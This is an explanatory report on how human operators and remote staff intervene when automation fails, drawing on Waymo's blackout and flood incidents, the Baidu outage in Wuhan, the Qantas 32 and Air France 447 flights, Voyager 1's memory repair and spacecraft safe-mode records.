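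Resuming control is only the first step in a recovery. A driver can grab the wheel within 2 seconds without knowing what is in the next lane. People reacted faster in urgent situations, perhaps partly because they acted before they understood what was happening. The remote operator of a driverless car starts out knowing even less, because they may have been helping another car on a different street.

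### Whether people and AI do better together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) ask more generally whether combining a person with a machine improves results. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* covers 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, with 370 measured effects. Each experiment reported how well people did alone, the AI did alone and the two did together.

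On average, the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The difference was −0.23 on a scale called Hedges' g:

*Hedges' g ≈ (average of one group − average of the other) ÷ standard deviation*

The combinations fell short by about a quarter of a standard deviation (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). They still did much better than people alone (g = 0.64), but adding a person usually did not improve on the AI enough to justify the combination.

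Combining people with AI produced better results than either alone when people outperformed the AI (g = 0.46), but adding a person made the results worse when the AI was better (g = −0.54). People who are good at a task are probably also better at recognising when to overrule the machine. The combinations also did worse at making decisions than at creating content such as text or images.

For vehicle operators doing routine work, this result implies that changing the delivery routes assigned by a better planner will probably make them worse. The OPS-USERS results on tracking and the airline pilots' costly southern route to Joliet also suggest this. The result is much weaker evidence about conditions that the planner was not designed for, where the person may be the better of the two. Most of the 106 experiments tested one judgement at a time, such as classifying an image, and did not involve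 equipment failures or a moving vehicle. Their AI systems are also several years old.

It is hard for the same operator to handle both plans that need intervention and plans that don't. An operator who learns from 99 good plans to leave the software alone is right about those plans, but must still recognise that the hundredth is different.

### Keeping operators ready

Practice can restore some of the readiness that operators lose under automation. In the driving studies, people who had already taken over once during the experiment were faster the next time. Bainbridge suggests letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or using a simulator where that is impractical. Simulator practice helps mainly with events that the trainer can foresee.

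Better alerts help operators detect and diagnose a problem before they repair it. Drivers responded faster to a sound or a vibration than to a visual warning alone, and a sound would probably have helped the Wing pilots too. But if every drone sounded an alarm at every gust of wind, control room staff would soon learn to ignore the alarms. An alert is most useful when it also gives the reason, because that shortens diagnosis as well as detection.

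Keeping operators involved is the most direct reply to Bainbridge, but the evidence for it is mixed. Mitchell and colleagues review an experiment by Ruff and others in which people supervised up to four drones. They performed best and understood the situation best when the software needed their approval before acting. In a later experiment, the same group found no difference between requiring approval and allowing a veto. People in the veto condition tended to carry out the software's proposal themselves before the software could act, so the two arrangements differed less in practice than in design.

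In *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems*, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) briefly returned an automated task to participants in the middle of a session. Those participants were better at detecting the automation's failures afterwards. This suggests that operators don't need to do the whole job by hand to stay alert.

All of these measures take up operators' time, which automation was supposed to save. In the 500-vehicle example, 12 operators have a combined 220 minutes to spare in a normal hour, or about 18 minutes each. They could spend some of that time practising on recorded failures, as long as they can stop when a real request arrives. If the company cuts the team to nine, each operator has less than 5 spare minutes an hour, and most vehicles that request help have to wait.

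## Robotaxis in blackouts and floods

Driverless-taxi companies employ remote staff to help cars in uncertain situations. On 20 December 2025, a blackout in San Francisco triggered help requests from many taxis run by Waymo, an Alphabet company, at about the same time, and some of the waiting cars blocked intersections. During floods in 2026, remote staff got a few cars moving again, but Waymo mostly responded by taking its fleet off the road.

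### How Waymo's remote assistance works

A Waymo car drives itself and sends a request to remote staff when it meets an ambiguous situation. The request goes to an available agent certified for that type of question. The agent may only have to check whether the car is clean, or may suggest a path around an obstacle. Waymo wrote to Senator Edward Markey in February 2026 that the car can reject the advice and that an exchange usually takes seconds. The agents do not watch the cars between requests.

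When a person drives a car remotely, even a short delay in the video link is dangerous. Waymo's median delay in each direction is about 150 milliseconds for agents in the United States and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. Such delays matter less when the car does its own driving. A long wait for an available agent can be a much bigger problem than the delay in the link.

Waymo has one tool that comes close to remote driving. A specially trained agent can make a stopped car creep forward at 2 mph, with the steering at a fixed angle, to get it off a fast road. By February 2026, nobody had used the tool outside training. Tesla told a senator that its staff may drive a car remotely as a last resort, at no more than 10 mph.

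The car can reject a remote agent's advice, but it can still make mistakes when that advice is wrong. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, cites a federal investigation of a Waymo car that passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after an agent gave the car incorrect information. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* (2026), the safety researcher Philip Koopman argues that the car and its remote assistant should be judged by whether they are acceptably safe together.

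Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives the latest staffing figures. On 17 February, about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one agent for every 43 cars. About half worked in the Philippines. How busy the agents were depended on how often cars needed help, which this ratio does not measure. They would be busy 71% of the time if each car needed a minute of help every hour, but only 14% of the time if each needed a minute every five hours.

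Waymo has not published how often its cars ask human agents for help. It says only that requests per mile have fallen and that the cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before an agent answers. Senator Markey's office asked seven companies how often their staff help the vehicles, and all seven refused to say.

### The San Francisco blackout

The blackout began when a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of the city. Waymo's software treats a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and then take turns. But sometimes a car also requested confirmation from an agent that it could go, and waited for an answer before moving.

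Waymo (2026) describes the day hour by hour in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services. The company detected the first dark traffic signals around noon, and for several hours its cars crossed them without notable trouble. Around 3 PM, it began returning some cars to their depot, but only because its own buildings had lost power. Around 5 PM, requests for confirmation rose far above normal and agents took longer to answer. Waymo suspended the service around 5:55 PM and hurried to park the cars or call them back. It resumed service the next day, except where the power was still out.

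Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals. But Waymo logged 1,593 "stoppage events" in the affected area between noon and 11 PM. The regulator defines these as stops of two minutes or more in which a car cannot proceed without outside help. In over 96% of them, the car ended up driving on by itself. In the rest, people had to retrieve the car.

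Waymo kept the number of stops, 1,593, confidential at a conference with the regulator on 9 January and disclosed it three weeks later. Only 829 Waymo cars drove in the area during those hours, an average of nearly two stops per car, so some accounts are wrong to report more than 1,500 stalled cars. Waymo says some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

The delays also affected emergency services. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that at least three Waymo cars obstructed them. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and Waymo cars blocked firefighters at two fires, including the one at the substation. According to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, city dispatchers called Waymo's first-responder hotline 31 times, and one spent 53 minutes on hold.

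### How one cause overloaded the staff

If one car waits a few minutes at a broken signal, other drivers go around it. The blackout knocked out signals across the city, so many cars sent confirmation requests at once, as in the earlier example of a fleet of 500 cars with 12 operators. Waymo had introduced the confirmation rule as a precaution in its early days, and it had worked in smaller outages.

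Some of the agents on duty may not have been able to help, because each agent answers only the types of request they are certified for. A surge in one type can overload some agents while others are free. Waymo has not said how many agents could answer questions about dark traffic signals that evening.

Waiting cars also made the congestion worse, which could delay more cars. Stanford CIS, a centre at Stanford Law School, points out that some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis. To clear such a jam, someone may have to free particular cars first, because telling the third car in a line to proceed doesn't help if the first is still waiting. This is difficult if remote staff treat each request separately.

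Waymo responded by changing the software so that cars would request confirmation from agents less often during a blackout. This suggests that the company thought many of the confirmations were unnecessary. If it was right, the agents only added delay at those intersections. To check this, outsiders would need to know how often an agent told a car to wait when it would otherwise have driven into danger, which Waymo has not published.

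### Waymo's changes and the Fourth of July

After the blackout, Waymo gave its staff a way to mark a region as without power, so that cars there have more information and send fewer requests. It also added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about broken signals. In December, almost an hour passed between the surge in requests and the decision to suspend service. The alert could shorten that delay.

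The changes in staffing are harder to judge. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo's representatives said the company had improved its ability to bring in staff during major incidents, trained the people who answer the hotline and begun to sort problems by urgency. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that they gave no number for the extra staff and did not commit to feeding the city's "avoid the area" notices into the cars' software.

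On 4 July, heavy traffic after a fireworks show stranded dozens of Waymo cars in and around the Presidio, a park in northern San Francisco. Some ran out of power and needed towing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). SFist's *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (2026) describes a line of robotaxis at one corner waiting behind a disabled Waymo instead of driving around it.

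Again, a single event had affected many cars at once, but a map of blacked-out areas doesn't help with a traffic jam that has another cause. Zoox, another robotaxi company, describes a more general safeguard in its reply to Senator Markey. It monitors how busy its remote staff are and, if necessary, brings in more of them or reduces the number of cars available. This could work whatever the cause, if the company acts before the cars get stuck.

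### Floods in San Antonio and Atlanta

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. The car detected that the water might be too deep, slowed down and drove in anyway. A current pulled it away, and Waymo had not recovered it when KSAT published *Waymo temporarily pauses San Antonio operations after vehicle entered flooded road* (2026).

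Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles because they could slow without stopping for potentially impassable water on faster roads, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which the company filed with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. The software detected the hazard but responded wrongly, and the report's chronology mentions no request for remote help. In the San Francisco blackout, by contrast, many cars had requested help they may not have needed. If a company reduces such requests after a blackout, it must therefore make sure its cars still request help or stop when they encounter a flood.

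On the day of the accident, Waymo restricted where and when all these cars could operate, using weather controls and changes to their maps. It was still developing a permanent remedy when it filed the report on 6 May.

The restrictions did not prevent another failure in Atlanta later that month. In the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026), Rachael Knudsen, a videographer for the newspaper, describes getting stuck in water three times on one trip, which took two and a half hours instead of 20 minutes. The car first got stuck in a flooded car park, and an agent had to reverse it out. It then drove into a flooded road at normal speed, stopped for 5–10 minutes and got out by itself. Finally, it took the deeper of two lanes under a bridge, and an agent had to reverse it again.

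Knudsen's account and Waymo's statement that its agents do not drive the cars could both be accurate, although they seem to conflict. An agent may have suggested a path backwards, which the car then followed by itself. A passenger in the back seat could not tell this apart from remote driving. Either way, the case suggests that a remote agent can rescue a car from water if its motor and radio still work.

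Waymo said that the storm had not been predicted and that the flooding began before the official flood advisory. A restriction that depends partly on forecasts can fail in those conditions. Waymo did not answer the newspaper's question about how a car would respond to a flood not caused by weather, such as one from a burst water main.

Waymo suspended its Atlanta service. It also paused service in Austin, Dallas, Houston and San Antonio that month because its cars had trouble avoiding flooded streets, according to CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding*.

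### The November floods in San Francisco

The problem returned on 18 November, when central San Francisco had its most rain for that date since 1918. Waymo had tracked the approaching storm and reduced the number of cars on the road, but it did not suspend service until about 11 AM. The mayor said at least five cars got stuck on flooded streets. Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026) includes one passenger's account of a car that stopped at a flooded intersection. Remote staff took half an hour to move it into the right-hand lane.

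Several of these cars stopped in or near the water and blocked other traffic. For a passenger, stopping is probably safer than driving on, which the car in San Antonio did. But a stopped car can obstruct an ambulance, so the car has to either stop somewhere safe or turn around before it reaches the water.

Five days later, with more storms on the way, Waymo suspended its Bay Area service at 4 AM. The company said it wanted to keep routes clear for emergency crews, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). Pausing early avoids the need to diagnose individual cars and puts no load on the remote staff. However, the company loses fares, and people who rely on the service have to travel another way. The company also has to decide before it knows how severe the storm will be, so the pause may prove unnecessary.

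### What remote staff, road crews and pauses achieved

| Event | Remote staff | People on site | Pause in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco blackout, December 2025 | Answered requests, often late; number not published | Waymo's crews or tow trucks retrieved cars 62 times; first responders moved two cars | From about 5:55 PM until the next day |
| San Antonio flood, April 2026 | No role reported | Had to recover the empty car | Yes, followed by restrictions on the whole driverless fleet |
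| Atlanta flood, May 2026 | Got one car out of water twice, according to its passenger | Recovered one car | Yes |
| San Francisco traffic jam, July 2026 | No role reported | Road crews cleared cars, some of them by towing | None reported |
| San Francisco flood, November 2026 | Moved one car after half an hour | No figures published | From about 11 AM until the next day |

Remote staff helped when a car could still move and needed only permission or a path. They could do nothing for a car with an empty battery, and the fire department reported that remote staff sometimes failed to move stalled cars that firefighters had called about. Only pausing the service stopped more cars from getting stuck, and Waymo still needed road crews to free those that already were.

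None of these events shows how much the remote staff helped. Over 96% of the stops in the blackout ended with the car driving on, but that is not the agents' success rate, because some cars may have resolved their own requests while they waited and others may have been stuck behind traffic that cleared. Waymo cautions that nobody can be certain a car needed the help it received without an expert review of each stop.

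The published record also leaves out most successful interventions. Newspapers have nothing to report when an agent guides a car around a flooded street in ten seconds, but a car that blocks an intersection for half an hour appears in videos, news reports and council hearings. Counting cases from press reports would therefore make remote staff look much less useful than they are.

There is also no baseline for how the cars would perform without human help. Senator Markey asked for a partial substitute, the share of remote sessions in which human input changed the car's driving plan, but Waymo treated the figure as a trade secret. The company could get closer to a baseline from its own logs by comparing each agent's answer with the car's own decision in the many cases where the car decided first. Those are probably the easier cases, so the comparison would understate how much agents help when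 a car remains uncertain.

### The outage in Wuhan

Baidu, a Chinese internet company, had a comparable failure on 31 March 2026. At about 9 PM, its robotaxis began to stop on roads in Wuhan. The police said over 100 cars had stopped because of a "system malfunction", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026). Some passengers were afraid to get out because their car had stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road.

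During a Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan, one passenger's screen showed a message that staff would arrive in 5 minutes, but nobody came. Other passengers were stuck for nearly two hours, according to local media cited in The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*. The police reported no injuries.

iFeng's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a Chinese technology column, says that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud computers and stopped where they were as a safety measure. Baidu has not confirmed this. It had still published neither the cause nor its remedies when it resumed a limited service in the suburbs in August, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

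If the column is right, extra remote staff would not have helped in Wuhan, because they could not have reached the cars. That would make Wuhan a harder case than San Francisco, where the agents could reach the cars but could not answer them all in time. Aurora (2026), which operates driverless trucks, says its vehicles should remain safe if no remote assistant answers, for example by pulling off the motorway. If a car instead stops in its lane, its passengers depend on people who have to get through the traffic it is blocking.

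### Rules on remote operation

California law now covers one of the delays that occurred in the blackout. AB 1777, a 2024 law, gave companies until 1 July 2026 to provide a phone line on which first responders can reach a human operator within 30 seconds. In December, a dispatcher had waited more than 50 minutes. However, a company could comply with the rule and still leave its cars waiting for remote assistance, and a quick answer is little use to a firefighter if the operator cannot move the car.

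From 2028, California will fine companies whose robotaxis obstruct emergency vehicles, according to TuttoTech's *Waymo sospende i robotaxi a San Francisco dopo numerosi blocchi* (2026). In November 2026, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from freeways after incidents involving emergency vehicles and construction sites, and the company then stopped using freeways in every state.

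Waymo told the utilities commission in January that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issue that the commission's new rules needed to address. City officials disagreed, and after the July traffic jam the mayor wrote to the state asking for tighter rules, KQED reports.

The United States has no federal standards for remote assistance, according to Senator Markey's office. Each company decides how many agents to employ, how long a car may wait and what a delayed car should do. Markey wants federal oversight, and his report concentrates on agents' driving licences, their location and the delay in the data link. Those may affect the quality of an agent's advice, but during the blackout too few agents were able to answer in time. A rule aimed at that problem would require companies to show that their staff could handle a surge in requests, or that their cars could manage without remote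 help.

China is moving towards the second option. According to iFeng, a draft national standard completed in June 2026 requires a driverless car to handle the situation by itself when its connection is unstable or remote assistance fails. A regulator could test this by cutting a car's connection at a traffic light that has lost power or on a flooded street. The test would also supply some of the missing baseline by showing how the car performs without remote help.

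## Records of failures in aircraft and spacecraft

Air accident investigators publish far more than robotaxi companies do about what people saw and did during a failure, often with timings to the second. They have published such accounts of an airliner that landed safely despite severe damage and of one that crashed after a brief sensor fault. NASA has also described how engineers repaired a computer on a spacecraft 24 billion kilometres away.

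### Qantas Flight 32

On 4 November 2010, an Airbus A380 left Singapore for Sydney with 469 people on board. About four minutes after take-off, a turbine disc in one of its left engines burst. Fragments pierced the wing and damaged about 650 wires. According to the Australian investigators' final report, *In-flight uncontained engine failure overhead Batam Island, Indonesia* (ATSB, 2013), the damage exceeded what regulators' guidance had led designers to plan for.

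The captain heard two bangs and set the autopilot to hold altitude and heading, which it did. The automatic thrust control had stopped working, so he set the engine power by hand. The ECAM monitoring system displayed a stream of alerts about the engines, hydraulics, electrics, brakes, fuel and flight controls. It ranked them by importance and gave the crew procedures to work through one at a time.

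The aircraft was controllable and had plenty of fuel, so the crew decided to circle near the airport while they dealt with the alerts. They asked air traffic control for 30 minutes but needed about 50.

The pilots first had to decide whether to believe the alerts. One concerned a hydraulic system powered by the engines on the right, although the damage was on the left. They checked other displays, discussed the matter and concluded that ECAM was probably working. Airbus later confirmed that every message matched a real condition. In Pritchett's helicopter experiment, by contrast, the pilots who trusted a similar screen crashed.

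The pilots still used their own judgement about the fuel system and decided not to move any more fuel between tanks, because they did not know whether the system was intact. One of them went into the cabin and saw fuel leaking from the left wing. The cabin crew had already tried to report the damage on the emergency line, but the pilots mistook its horn for another ECAM warning and cancelled it.

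The software for calculating the landing distance caused another problem. When the crew entered nine failed systems and the aircraft's maximum landing weight, it gave no result, because at that weight it added a safety allowance for each failed system. When they entered the actual weight, which was 41 tonnes higher, it added the allowance only once. The heavier aircraft therefore seemed to need less runway, and the software calculated that it could stop with 100 metres to spare.

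The crew landed an hour and 46 minutes after the engine failed and stopped about 150 metres from the end of the runway. Airbus later calculated that full braking would have stopped the aircraft in 2,300 of the 4,000 metres available, so the margin was larger than it looked.

Fuel was now leaking near very hot brakes, and the crew could not shut down one of the engines. They kept the passengers on board while firefighters covered the fuel with foam, then sent them down a staircase on the other side. Nobody on board was hurt. An evacuation by slide would have been faster, but in a US study of emergency evacuations, 8% of people were injured. At that rate, about 35 of the 440 passengers would have been hurt.

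The automation could not have completed this flight alone because its automatic landing function had failed. But the crew still had a lot of working equipment, and the damage had only a minor effect on the aircraft's handling in later simulator tests. Three extra pilots happened to be in the cockpit, but ATSB investigators think the usual two would probably have managed without them, perhaps more slowly.

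In 1989, a similar engine burst on a DC-10 disabled all the hydraulic systems that moved its flight controls. The aircraft crashed while trying to land at Sioux City, Iowa, and 111 of the 296 people on board died. The different outcomes are poor evidence of the two crews' relative skill, because the Qantas pilots could still steer normally.

### Air France Flight 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two copilots in the cockpit, and the autopilot was flying the aircraft at 35,000 feet. Ice crystals then probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The speed on the left-hand display fell from about 275 knots to 60, the autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode with fewer protections.

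BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French investigators, gives the times of the events that followed:

| Time after the autopilot disconnected | Event |
|---|---|
| Almost at once | One copilot takes the controls and raises the nose |
| 11 seconds | The other copilot says they have lost the speeds |
| 31 seconds | The left-hand speed display is correct again |
| 46 seconds | A continuous stall warning begins; the pilot applies full thrust and keeps raising the nose |
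| About 1 minute | All three speed displays agree |
| 1 minute 37 seconds | The captain returns; the stall warning stops soon afterwards |
| About 2 minutes 12 seconds | The pilot lowers the nose, and the warning starts again |
| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The aircraft hits the sea |

An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift. To recover, the pilot has to lower the nose. On this flight, the pilot raised it to 11 degrees within about ten seconds, and the aircraft climbed and lost speed. The other copilot noticed the climb and asked him several times to descend. He lowered the nose somewhat, but not enough.

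The crew detected the original fault quickly but did not respond correctly. Pilots who lose their speed readings are normally supposed to hold a known combination of nose angle and engine power until they can trust the readings again. BEA investigators found that the crew never connected the missing speeds with this procedure and never diagnosed the stall.

The stall warning may have added to the confusion. It stopped when the speed readings became invalid, although the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet per minute. When the pilot finally lowered the nose, the readings returned and so did the warning. He could easily have concluded that lowering the nose, the correct action, was making things worse, though the recordings don't show whether he did.

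All three pilots had practised flying with unreliable speed readings in a simulator during the 2008–09 training season, and the pilot at the controls had done so only four months before the crash. The stall training in his record dates from 2004. According to Flying magazine, the investigators concluded that the crew were "completely surprised" and eventually suffered "the total loss of cognitive control of the situation."

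The copilot took the controls almost immediately, so this handover might have counted as a success in research on takeover times. But his actions destabilised the aircraft, and steadier flying for about a minute would probably have got it through the fault. Someone did have to take the controls to keep the wings level, because the aircraft began to roll to the right when the autopilot disconnected.

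### Voyager 1

Voyager 1, a NASA probe launched in 1977, stopped sending readable data on 14 November 2023. It was still receiving commands and otherwise seemed to be working normally. Nothing on board could repair the fault, so the probe kept transmitting unusable data for five months.

The engineers had to diagnose the problem without the usual reports on the spacecraft's health. In early March, they sent a command that prompted one of the onboard computers to transmit the contents of its memory. According to NASA's *Engineers Pinpoint Cause of Voyager 1 Issue, Are Working on Solution*, about 3% of that memory was corrupted. The engineers suspected a single failed chip, which might have worn out or been hit by a particle from space.

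The engineers could not repair the chip, so they decided to move the code stored on it. No other part of the memory could hold all of it. NASA JPL's *NASA’s Voyager 1 Resumes Sending Engineering Updates to Earth* describes how they divided the code into sections, stored these in different places and adjusted them to work together. They also had to update every reference to the code's old location.

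The engineers began by moving the code that packages data about Voyager 1's health, which they sent on 18 April 2024. A radio signal took 22.5 hours to reach the spacecraft, and the reply took just as long. On 20 April, they received readable data about its condition for the first time since November. They still had to move the code that packages its scientific data.

The benefit of human intervention is clearer here than in either airliner case. The months before the repair show roughly how the spacecraft would have performed with automation alone, and the fault showed no sign of correcting itself. The engineers also made a change that the spacecraft's software was not designed to make.

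### Time, information and practice

| | Qantas 32 | Air France 447 | Voyager 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 1 hour 46 minutes from failure to landing | 46 seconds until the continuous stall warning | Five months until the first readable data |
| Information | Many alerts, all valid, plus a look from the cabin | Wrong speeds for up to a minute, then a stall warning that stopped and restarted | Almost none until the memory readout |
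| Practice | Trained to work through alerts in order | A recent simulator exercise on doubtful speeds | Devised the repair after the fault occurred |

Time seems to have mattered most, but the crews partly determined how much they had. The Qantas pilots gained time by circling instead of landing immediately. The Air France crew also started in level flight, but lost most of their time when the aircraft climbed and stalled. The Voyager engineers could wait for months because the spacecraft could keep operating without them.

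All three speed displays on the Air France aircraft agreed again more than three minutes before the crash, but by then the pilots had lost track of what the aircraft was doing, so more information might not have saved them. The Voyager engineers had much less information at first, but they had enough time to request what they needed.

Total flying hours are a poor measure of relevant practice. The five Qantas pilots had over 72,000 hours between them, compared with about 9,500 for the two Air France copilots. But the more experienced copilot had 4,479 hours on his type of aircraft, more than three times as many as any of the Qantas pilots had on the A380. Neither total hours nor hours on type measure how often a pilot had recovered from a stall or handled several failures at once.

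These three cases cannot show how much time, information and practice each contribute, because all three factors differ at once. The faults differ too.

### How often spacecraft enter safe mode

Spacecraft records come closer than accident files to showing how often intervention succeeds. When a spacecraft enters safe mode, as the Curiosity rover does after certain irregularities, its team can log the event whether or not the recovery succeeds, so the logs can include successes that accident files leave out.

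Gereshes' *Missed Thrust Events in Deep Space Trajectories* (2019), a blog post, summarises a study of 240 safe-mode events on missions beyond Earth. It gives a spacecraft a 60% chance of entering safe mode within 200 days. If the risk is constant over time, the chance of at least one event is:

*1 − e^(−time ÷ average interval between events)*

If the risk is constant over time, a 60% chance of an event within 200 days means an average interval of about 218 days and a 96% chance of at least one event in two years. These figures are approximate because, in the study's formula, the risk can change with the time since the last event.

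An organisation with ten such spacecraft would therefore handle about 17 safe modes a year, which gives its engineers regular practice. Pilots get almost no practice with a real engine burst. The certification rules for the A380's engines allowed at most one hazardous failure per 100 million engine hours. At that rate, even if the Qantas captain had spent all his 15,140 flying hours in four-engine aircraft, his chance of having experienced such a failure would be about 1 in 1,650.

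Recovery times vary widely. Juno, a probe orbiting Jupiter, entered safe mode around its 71st close approach to the planet and was back to normal by 10 April 2025, according to SatNews' *NASA's Juno back to normal operations after entering safe mode* (2025). The Mars orbiter MAVEN was in safe mode for an extended period before resuming work in May 2022. SatNews' *Safe Mode* reports that MAVEN switched to navigating by the stars as part of its recovery.

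Safe mode does not always protect a spacecraft. According to doc.surf's *Safe mode in spacecraft*, an online reference page, the solar observatory SOHO was nearly lost in 1998 and took four months to return to normal operations. Mars Global Surveyor entered safe mode in 2006 at the wrong angle to the Sun, which overheated and destroyed its batteries.

Safe mode can harm a mission even when it successfully protects the spacecraft. Some spacecraft have efficient but weak engines that must run for weeks or months to reach their destination. If safe mode interrupts the thrust, a short burst afterwards cannot make up for it, and the spacecraft may miss its target planet.

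### Faults on crewed missions

Faults are common on crewed missions as well. *Extreme Problem Solving*, by McTigue, Parisi and colleagues, counts 362 anomalies on the 11 crewed Apollo missions, about 33 per mission. The International Space Station had 67 high-priority anomalies between 2002 and 2019. Eighteen of these, about one a year, involved the station's own systems and needed urgent diagnosis.

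McTigue and colleagues attribute the continued success of these missions to experts on the ground. When something goes wrong on the space station, more than 80 specialists with over 600 years of combined console experience are ready to respond. They often have data that the astronauts cannot see. This explanation is plausible, but the counts alone do not show how many of the anomalies would have caused serious harm without the specialists, because spare equipment and automatic protection may have contained some of them.

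The arrangement also depends on a fast radio link. On a mission to Mars, a message could take up to 20 minutes each way, so a crew of about four would have to handle urgent faults alone. The space station's record is therefore weak evidence of how well such a crew would cope. They would have less information and fewer specialists, and unlike the Voyager engineers, they could not always wait.

### What accident files leave out

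Accident files are a poor basis for estimating how often pilots recover from malfunctions. Suppose pilots face 1,000 serious malfunctions and recover from 990 of them. If only the other ten lead to investigations, the files contain ten failed recoveries and no successful ones. If better training then cuts the failed recoveries to five, the files will still contain no successful ones.

Real files also include some successful interventions. Investigators studied Qantas 32 because the aircraft was damaged, although the crew landed it safely. The Sioux City crash is recorded as a fatal accident, but 185 people survived it. Such cases tend to be dramatic, however, and investigators have much less to study when a pilot notices a faulty sensor and switches to another.

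The Air France investigation included a study of other A330 and A340 flights that temporarily lost reliable speed readings while cruising. Researchers estimating how well pilots handle that fault need to count those flights as well as the one that crashed. They also need to know what each crew did, because on some flights the readings may have returned before the pilots' response made any difference.

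A US trade association compiled a broader record of engine bursts, identifying 67 disc bursts in one class of jet engine between 1969 and 2006. In 58 of them, debris escaped the engine housing. This record is a better indication of how often discs burst, but it does not measure how well pilots respond.

Recordings can also preserve failed interventions better than successful ones. The cockpit voice recorder on the Qantas aircraft kept only the latest two hours. Because one engine kept running after the landing, the recorder kept recording and overwrote the moment of the failure and all the crew's work on the alerts. Investigators had to reconstruct that work from other data and the pilots' memories. The Air France recorder stopped when the aircraft hit the sea, so it preserved the crew's whole failed attempt to recover.

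Airlines can record more successful interventions by examining data from routine flights or by putting trained observers in the cockpit. Observers can record small malfunctions that the crew fixes and never reports, and note whether the pilots or the automation noticed them first. However, pilots may be more careful when watched, and an observer could spend a whole career without seeing an engine burst. Observation is therefore most useful for estimating how pilots handle common faults, while evidence about the rarest ones comes mainly from accidents and simulators.
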